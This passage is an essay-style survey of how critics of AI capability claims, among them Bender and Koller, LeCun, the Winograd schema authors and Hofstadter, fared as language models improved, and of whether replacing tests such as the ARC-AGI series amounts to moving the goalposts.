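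The octopus resembles the man in John Searle's Chinese room, except that Searle's man answers every question perfectly, so his failure to understand never shows. Bender and Koller predicted that their octopus's answers would eventually reveal that it did not understand, which made their argument riskier than Searle's and easier to learn from.

Their plainest prediction turned out to be wrong. They wrote that adding three and five was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced later in 2020, was such a model. OpenAI reported that it got every two-digit addition in their test right when the prompt included some solved examples. Text contains many sums, and apparently a large enough network can work out the rule from them.

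This does not refute the argument about meaning, partly because of how Bender and Koller framed it. They claimed only that a text-trained system would fail a "sufficiently sensitive" test, so a defender can say that any test a machine passes was not sensitive enough. They also considered programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages. If those ever matched programs trained on translated pairs, they wrote in advance, it might follow that accurate translation does not require understanding.

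The story of the bear also has a gap. A needs only words in reply, and an octopus that had overheard thousands of conversations about bears and sticks might find useful ones. Bender and Koller answered that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies, because people constantly have new things to say. This assumes that the octopus works by memorising, but GPT-3 got two-digit sums right, presumably without having stored each one.

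In 2021 Bender and three co-authors gave this view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper mostly about the costs and risks of ever larger models. A stochastic parrot strings words together according to how probable the sequences are, without reference to what they mean. The term describes how the text is produced, so it implies nothing about how good the text will be.

Bender has not softened her position. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) writes that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that researchers make unsupported claims to have achieved general "natural language understanding". She says people lump together protein folding, chess, translation and conversation, although separate, purpose-built systems do them. She is right about protein folding, but translation and conversation are a poor example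 because one language model can do both, and even GPT-2 attempted them.

Bender and Koller's 2020 argument is narrower than its reputation suggests. They allowed that a system might learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from data in which people had marked how sentences relate. Most leading models now learn from images and human feedback as well as text, so their success neither refutes nor supports the argument.

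### LeCun's moving table

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and then Meta for years, had defended GPT-2 against Marcus. When Marcus first published GPT-2's counting errors in October 2019, LeCun attributed them to a quirk of numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the program on, but he too doubted that text was enough.

In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun said that machines had less common sense than a house cat. As an example, he said everybody knows that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so even a vastly larger GPT would never learn it from text.

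LeCun's example was a good one because it is precise and anyone can check it. Language models now answer the question easily, but the result is less clear than it looks, because many of them are also trained on images and LeCun's description has been on the web for years. Still, he probably underestimated how much text implies without stating it, as in the many stories that mention spilled drinks and jolted tables.

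LeCun kept the general claim and later defended it by comparing amounts of data, as *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* reports. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerve carries about a megabyte per second, the child has taken in nearly 10¹⁴ bytes. LeCun compared this with a body of text that would take a person 400,000 years to read, and concluded that training on text alone is "never going to" produce human-level intelligence.

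The arithmetic is correct, but much of what the eye takes in repeats what it took in a moment earlier. People born blind receive none of this information and are no less intelligent, though they do have touch and hearing. LeCun's "never" is also tied to a particular method. He called learning to fill in missing information "our best shot at the moment" in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, and he wanted machines to do it with video. He therefore disagreed with Marcus about the method and with OpenAI about the data.

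### The defeat of the Winograd schemas

Language models did well on the Winograd schemas sooner than on most of the other tests. Each schema is a question about what a pronoun refers to, and GPT-2 had answered 70.7 per cent of them correctly. By November 2019, nine months after GPT-2 was announced, another language model had reached 90.1 per cent on the same 273 questions. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) says the test "has been defeated".

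Two of the test's three creators, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, agreed. They wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) with Marcus, Vid Kocijan and one other researcher. As a graduate student, Kocijan, the paper's first author, had built the first system that did much better than chance on the test. In 2011, another researcher had warned Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably crack it.

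The obituary denies that success on the schemas showed common sense. Several of its reasons are about the test:

- The best systems had trained on similar questions. Its creators saw no point in teaching a program to solve schemas specifically, because the schemas were only meant to sample a wider ability.
- Some schemas were too easy. Of the 273 questions, 37 had answers that simple word associations give away. For example, people talk of repairing roofs, but not of repairing trees.
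- Models that chose the right answer often could not pick out the right explanation for it.

The easy questions explain little of the 90.1 per cent score, which means 246 right answers. Even if the model got all 37 easy ones right, it must have answered 209 of the other 236 correctly, or 89 per cent. Training on similar questions is a better objection. Kocijan and colleagues cite experiments by Yanai Elazar and others in which scores dropped significantly once the researchers corrected for such problems, though the experiments covered only systems trained on labelled examples.

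Models that solved the Winograd Schema Challenge still produced nonsense about everyday situations. In "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge", Vid Kocijan and his colleagues therefore concluded that a program can work out pronouns without general common sense, and that it had been a mistake to assume otherwise. They had believed that solving the challenge would lead to machines that could do tasks people consider uniquely human, and they found its defeat "sobering".

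Davis and Morgenstern openly reclassified the achievement. They had said on record that a program would need common sense to pass the test. When programs passed, they dropped that claim but still held that the programs lacked common sense, and they explained why. But their verdict depends on the programs failing elsewhere, so it gets weaker as those failures become rarer.

Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this outcome in an email to Davis in February 2011, writing that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". He wrote this before any program had passed, so it was not an excuse made after a defeat.

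### The models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody quoted here has published a full rerun of Marcus's prompts or the Winograd schemas on the models of 2025 or 2026. A rerun would not prove much now, because the questions and answers have been on the web for years, and articles about them explain what earlier programs got wrong.

Marcus has since moved on to other examples. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a 2025 forum post, argues that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can double-check their work and so do much better on the kinds of task he said AI could not do. The post adds that these are still language models, with a lot of extra reinforcement learning.

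Newer problems are better for testing whether a model can do more than recall memorised answers. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score by solving five of the six new problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that systems descended from GPT-2 can only imitate the surface of reasoning. It fits better with a narrower version of Marcus's claim, because he always said that text prediction needed something added to it. Reinforcement learning is an addition, though not the explicit knowledge and cognitive models he had proposed.

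### Hofstadter changes his mind

In 2018 Hofstadter wrote that much bigger databases would not bring understanding, and he later criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3 energetically. In a podcast interview released in June 2023, he said his core beliefs were collapsing and called the experience traumatic. He had expected computers to take hundreds of years to rival human minds, but he now thought it might take five years, or twenty, and he found the prospect terrifying.

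He would never have thought that "deep thinking" could come out of networks like GPT-4, in which signals pass in only one direction while the program works out each word. He said his surprise "just shows that I'm naive". He also listed better translation among the achievements that had shaken him.

Hofstadter took both ways out of Shannon's dilemma. In 1996 he reacted to Deep Blue by deciding that chess does not require thought. With language, he kept his belief that using it well takes real thinking, and began to wonder whether the machines were doing some. He said more advanced systems gave him the feeling that something there "merits the word 'I'".

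His change of mind doesn't prove that his later view was right. In 2018 he had warned that fluent text fools people into seeing a mind behind it, and Bender could say that it has now fooled him. He also said that the programs still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people. But he admitted he had been wrong after watching machines do several of the things he had said they could not do.

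The table applies the four questions to each critic.

| Critic | Standard stated in advance? | Kind of claim | What later models refuted | What the critic did next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marcus | Yes, from 2018, but without a pass mark | Present-state and method-bound | The implication that larger models would keep failing at such examples | Admitted that answers had improved; kept the standard |
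| Bender and Koller | Yes, in 2020 | Method-bound | That no pure language model could do simple sums; not the argument about meaning | Bender kept her position; no withdrawal of the claim about sums found |
| LeCun | Yes, in 2022 | Method-bound | Probably his example of the table; not the general claim | Repeated the general claim |
| Davis and Morgenstern | Yes, in 2012 | Conditional | That solving the schemas takes common sense, if the winning programs lacked it | Admitted the mistake in print |
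| Hofstadter | Yes, in 2018 | Method-bound and conditional | That more data would not bring really good translation | Said openly that his beliefs were collapsing |

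## Whether changing the standard is common, and when it is justified

Few critics of chess, Go and language programs changed their standard without saying so. But most of these critics were prominent people who knew that others might quote them. Members of the public rarely publish their standards, so psychologists have used experiments to study those standards.

### What people call essential to being human

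Santoro and Monin (2023) ran five studies with 5,111 participants to find out whether news about AI changes people's ideas of human nature. They first sorted human attributes into "shared" ones that people think AI also has, such as using logic or language, and "distinctive" ones that people think only humans have, such as having a personality or beliefs. According to Stanford's business school, participants rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, but only slightly more capable on the shared ones.

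In the main experiment, about 400 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and about 400 others read one on the remarkable features of trees. Everyone then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctive attributes such as personality, morality and relationships.

Santoro and Monin called this the AI effect, though that term usually refers to people deciding that a task takes less intelligence once a machine can do it. Someone can decide that morality matters more than they had thought without changing their mind about how much intelligence chess or logic takes. The result fits better with Larry Tesler's view that people define humanity by what machines and animals cannot do.

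The experiment also compared two groups after a single article, so it shows a difference in averages but cannot show how long the change lasts. In a blog post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers asked whether people who routinely use AI still feel threatened by its advances, and whether people will eventually get used to them.

People don't always respond to AI by stressing how different they are from it. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when autonomous agents had social and emotional abilities, people credited them with a humanlike mind and then saw other people as less human. When the agents' abilities were unlike any that humans have, it found a contrast effect instead. The study was not a replication, because it measured how people judged other people, not which attributes they considered essential. But it suggests the reaction depends on the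 kind of machine people have in mind.

We can learn little from this about experts, who know more about the machines and may have published an opinion that others can hold them to. Douglas Hofstadter seemed to show Santoro and Monin's effect in 1996, when he ranked music above chess, but by 2023 he was doing the opposite with language.

### Why the famous cases mislead

Deep Blue, AlphaGo and GPT-2 are famous because they succeeded, which makes them a biased sample for judging sceptics. Suppose 100 experts each say that a different feat is more than ten years away, and 80 of them turn out to be right. A writer who starts from the feats that machines achieved within ten years will find only the 20 experts who were wrong, so the sceptics will seem to have been wrong every time.

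The record should also include optimists' failures. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed old forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, going back to the original sources for many of them, and found that hype about human-level AI had peaked between 1956 and 1973. Herbert Simon's 1957 chess forecast was one of several that failed. The table shows other forecasts from the review whose dates have passed.

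| Who | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | Machines will design better machines and transform science by 1978 | Wrong |
| US advisory committee | 1966 | No machine translation of general scientific text is in immediate prospect | Right |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | Wrong |
| I. J. Good | 1970 | A machine far beyond human intellect will exist by about 1994, give or take ten years | Wrong |
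| 27% of 67 computer scientists | 1972 | Adult human-level intelligence in 20 years or less | Wrong |
| 32% of the same group | 1972 | The same in 20 to 50 years | Wrong |
| 42% of the same group | 1972 | The same in more than 50 years | Right |

The last three rows come from the earliest expert survey that Muehlhauser knew of. Their percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. The survey's fifty-year horizon ended in 2022, so the most sceptical respondents were right and most of the group was too optimistic. People tell this story less often than the one about Hubert Dreyfus and the chess program.

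The committee's forecast about translation may have been partly self-fulfilling, because the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation after the report. Still, decades passed before machines could translate scientific text well, even though other countries were free to continue the research.

Optimists are also misquoted. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Minsky vehemently denied saying this, and later said the quotation was made up. The article had other problems, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and suggesting that a robot that could barely manage straight corridors could explore the moon for months.

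Muehlhauser also defends Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI. But in economics, people can have a comparative advantage in a job even if machines are better at everything, provided that the machines' lead is smallest there. Simon may therefore have meant his prediction literally, in which case it was wrong.

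By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be, and few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility. They may have overcorrected, since most of the well-known forecasts for Go made between 1997 and 2014 predicted too long a wait, whereas the forecasts of the 1960s had predicted one that was far too short.

Surveys led by Katja Grace allow a fairer check because hundreds of AI researchers answered the same questions. In the 2016 survey, the median estimates were that AI would outperform people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. Language models were writing passable school essays by early 2023. An error of about three years in a ten-year forecast is modest, and much smaller than the errors of the 1960s.

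The researchers' dates for human-level AI depended heavily on the wording of the question. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that in a later survey the median date was 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for full automation of labour. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so it is hard to see how both dates could be right. Neither date is much use as a standard for judging whether the experts were sceptics.

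The collections of older forecasts have their own bias. In one that Muehlhauser examined, about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or people whom one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012. Such a sample can't be used to estimate how often experts in general are wrong. In 2014, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues studied five famous predictions, including Dreyfus's, and concluded that experts were generally overconfident and their timelines unreliable.

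The three famous cases are therefore not typical of the whole record, in which optimists have been wrong at least as badly as sceptics. They are more typical of forecasts made since the 1990s.

### The case for replacing a test

Examiners can't observe general ability directly, so they test intelligence with a task that seems to need it. This often works for people, because a person who plays chess brilliantly can also hold a conversation. The test fails if somebody can build a machine that does the task and nothing else.

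Some invented numbers show why a rational person might then trust the test less. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new machine has general intelligence. You expect a machine that has it to pass the test 90 per cent of the time, and a narrow machine to pass only 5 per cent of the time. If the machine passes, the probability that it has general intelligence rises to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%.

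You then learn that narrow machines built for this test pass 60 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

Your idea of general intelligence and the machine's score haven't changed, but you have learned that the test was a worse measure of general intelligence than you thought.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, gives the strongest version of this argument. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Programmers can produce almost any level of skill at one task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, so the skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a related point in 2021, when she called it a fallacy to treat progress on a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence.

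Hernández-Orallo concludes that specialised systems need tests of particular tasks, and general systems need tests of abilities. He thinks that tests of tasks often measure a system's designers. On this view, the Deep Blue team defeated Kasparov with the help of a powerful computer.

His paper also shows how a standard can change while the questions stay the same. A program's average-case performance is its mean score over a set of problems, weighted by how likely each problem is to come up. Its worst-case performance is its lowest score on any of them. The Go program KataGo is superhuman on average but can lose to an amateur in the worst case. Gary Marcus tests something close to the worst case when he offers to find examples that a language model gets wrong, while Scott Alexander's count of right answers was a kind of average. A critic who switches to the worst case after the average has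 become impressive should say that the standard has changed.

### The case against

If critics discard every test that a machine passes, their claim that machines lack intelligence can never be refuted. Seymour Papert complained in 1968 that people could go on adding requirements indefinitely. The result of the calculation above depends on the figure of 60 per cent and how one arrives at it. For chess there was good evidence for the figure, since Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess. But a critic could also start by assuming that machines are not intelligent, and conclude when one passes a test that unintelligent things can pass it. This reasoning is circular and could be used to dismiss any test.

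A long series of abandoned tests may also be evidence that people are bad at guessing which tasks need general intelligence. Or it may be evidence that general intelligence is largely a collection of the abilities tested, and that machines were acquiring them one at a time while critics dismissed each one. The first explanation fits chess and Go well. It fits language models less well, because a single model can translate, write programs and solve olympiad problems.

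Replacing a test seems justified when there is evidence, apart from the pass itself, that the test was a poor proxy. It helps if the critic said beforehand what a pass would show, and says afterwards what it did show. The next test should also come with a score that the critic would accept, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the critic is improving the measurement or protecting a conclusion.

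Standards can also fall, as Adnan Darwiche pointed out about machine translation, and he saw no harm in that if people noticed.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The ARC-AGI tests are a good example because their makers have published the purpose of each version and replaced it when machines caught up. In the first version, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers should not help. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that this was meant to block the shortcuts behind claims of superhuman machine performance at games such as Go.

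It blocked them only partly. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In December 2024 ARC Prize said that a large fraction of the puzzles seemed vulnerable to this kind of method and carried little useful signal about general intelligence. It announced that a second version, in preparation since the summer, would come out in 2025.

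Later that month, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with far more computing power. The organisers had published both the fault and their plan to fix it before they announced o3's score, though someone who knew only that ARC-AGI-2 followed o3's success could easily accuse them of moving the goalposts. In January, Knoop and Chollet (2025), in *ARC Prize Foundation*, wrote that future versions would aim to shrink the gap between people and AI on basic abilities towards zero.

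ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but used puzzles that took people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24 per cent. On 4 December 2026 the organisers announced that four teams had passed the 85 per cent threshold for the main prize and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, had reached 91.25 per cent. According to FinanzNachrichten's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), which carries the winning team's press release, Chen's system ran without internet access and used open-source AI.

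There are two good reasons to think ARC-AGI-2 was also an imperfect proxy. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. That model is smaller than the smallest GPT-2, and it beat the previous year's best entry, though on a different set of puzzles.

The other reason is that large models may have been trained on similar puzzles. The tests encode each colour as a number. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or explain the code, but the model's reasoning matched the numbers to the right colours. The foundation believes that developers had trained their models, deliberately or not, on enough similar puzzles to reduce the need to adapt to new ones. The correct colours show that the model had learned the format, but not how much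 of its score came from such training.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 are "solvable by humans" in the sense that between two and ten people tried each one and at least two solved it. One person trying all the puzzles would not necessarily solve them all, so a machine that scores 91 per cent may well be ahead of many people.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can choose from a few actions, but gets no instructions and doesn't know what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. They are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

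A machine's score depends on how many actions it needs on its first attempt. If a typical successful person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the machine needs *a*, the machine's score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)²,

up to a cap. A machine that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 therefore gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more than earlier ones. This penalises blind trial and error, the weakness that had spoiled the first version.

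The foundation also said that to beat the test, a machine must match or exceed human efficiency, on average, in private games it has never seen. At launch the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. In May the newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

Scores then jumped on 3 September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software that connected it to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The table also includes the results that Faisal reported in December.

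| Model | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best model at launch, March 2026 | 0.5% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard set-up treats all models alike, which matters for ranking them. For comparing a machine with a person, the adapter seems at least as fair, since people playing a game remember what they were thinking a minute ago. Unlike the aids that the foundation had warned about at launch, the adapter contains no advice about particular games. With one set of strategies that researchers had written for particular games, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another.

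Still, the foundation did change its rules, openly and in the machines' favour. At launch it said its official leaderboard would not use this kind of added software, which it called a harness. In September it decided to publish labelled results for both set-ups.

More importantly, ARC Prize also admitted that it had been wrong to expect AI to remain less efficient than people. Before launch, its researchers had thought that even a model that finished a game would need many more actions than a person. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize called this a major milestone and wrote that Astra "clears this bar".

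### Did beating the test show general intelligence?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on launch day that people might look back on Astra as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports objections from researchers and benchmark creators, including that the record scores relied on "heavy prompt optimization". That phrase is a poor description of OpenAI's adapter, which preserves the model's own reasoning. Another objection was that rival developers could not use the adapter, but Google's model has since shown a similar gain with an adapter.

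The organisers did not call Astra AGI either. They said they had made clear at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and pointed out that their games are small, predictable and closed-ended, unlike the real world. In their launch paper, they had called the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target" that would require new versions.

This defence is mostly convincing, but the foundation contributed to the confusion. It put "AGI" in the name of the test and wrote that the official leaderboard should help the public sense how close the best models were to human-level general intelligence. A reader who took that literally would conclude from a score of 99.9 per cent that the best models were very close.

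The same paper said that AI reasoning remained tied to what a model had learned about a subject, and that the latest models showed limited ability to handle new subjects. Astra's results count against that, at least for simple games. ARC Prize accepted that the model represented "meaningful progress towards generalization".

Astra did not match people on cost. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but it chose to measure efficiency only in actions. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. A critic could reasonably say that efficiency should include money. But anyone who accepted the count of actions in March and switched to dollars in September should acknowledge that they are changing the standard.

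Aguilera Briones argues that evidence about what machines can do will not settle such disputes, because rival definitions of AGI measure different things. He examined the claim that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held under a definition based on performance but not under Chollet's, which is based on learning new skills. His evidence on Chollet's definition included the 24 per cent score on ARC-AGI-2, which has since been beaten. So new evidence can matter a great deal once people agree on a definition.

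He also proposes asking who wrote a definition, who gains from the result and who may revise it. OpenAI has an obvious interest in announcing AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation is a non-profit, but it also has an interest in the outcome, since it would have little to do if nobody needed another test.

It is now developing ARC-AGI-4 for the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, the new version is about an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. This could be a bigger change than the earlier revisions. All three previous versions used tasks that ordinary people could do without training, so the series would end when nobody could find such a task that machines failed. ARC-AGI-4 will keep that original purpose if untrained people can pass it. But if it asks for inventions that would impress experts, a machine could fail it and still match nearly everyone,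 because most people rarely invent anything important. The same is true of Demis Hassabis's proposal that AI should invent a game as deep as Go.

### Unfamiliar video games

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues have described another limit that people can check. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports their 2026 paper, in which they wrote that a language model facing a game it has not seen before will meet "almost certain failure". (The article also repeats that some people had thought AlphaGo's feat impossible, without naming any of them.)

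Their claim was about the situation at the time, and the scores at ARC-AGI-3's launch supported it. It no longer holds in that general form, because by September Astra was finishing almost all of a set of unfamiliar games, more efficiently than the typical person who completed them.

But Togelius and his colleagues proposed a much harder test. A model would have to win the 100 most popular games on the online game store Steam or on Apple's App Store, without training on any of them beforehand and with only about as much playing time as a person needs. They wrote that researchers were "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting" this. Nobody quoted here has reported a model that passes, so this part of the claim appears to stand.

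Success at ARC-AGI-3 does not show that a machine can play commercial games, many of which run in real time, have detailed three-dimensional worlds and last for dozens of hours. AI systems have made some progress on such games. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, which combines a game-playing system with the company's Gemini language model and can play some three-dimensional games it was not trained on.

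Togelius and his colleagues attribute the human advantage to life experience, since players know about objects, doors and horses before they start. The paper's comparison of learning speeds is less impressive than it sounds. One program that learned by curiosity needed about four million key presses, or 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while people usually master a new game's mechanics in under ten hours. Astra's results come from a different kind of system, which starts with a great deal of knowledge from text and images.

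Togelius also argues that a machine would probably need real creativity, planning and abstract thought to pass. Hofstadter made the same kind of conditional claim about chess. If a machine did pass, Shannon's dilemma would arise again, this time about creativity.

The test needs more exact terms before it can settle anything. Sales rankings change constantly, so the examiners would have to fix the list on a particular date. A model may also have learned from detailed online guides to many popular games, so the fairest choices would be games released after its training ended. Winning is harder to define in open-ended games. Players can complete missions in *Red Dead Redemption*, an open-world western, but they disagree about what it would mean to win. The examiners could require the model to finish the main story, and would need to say so before play starts.
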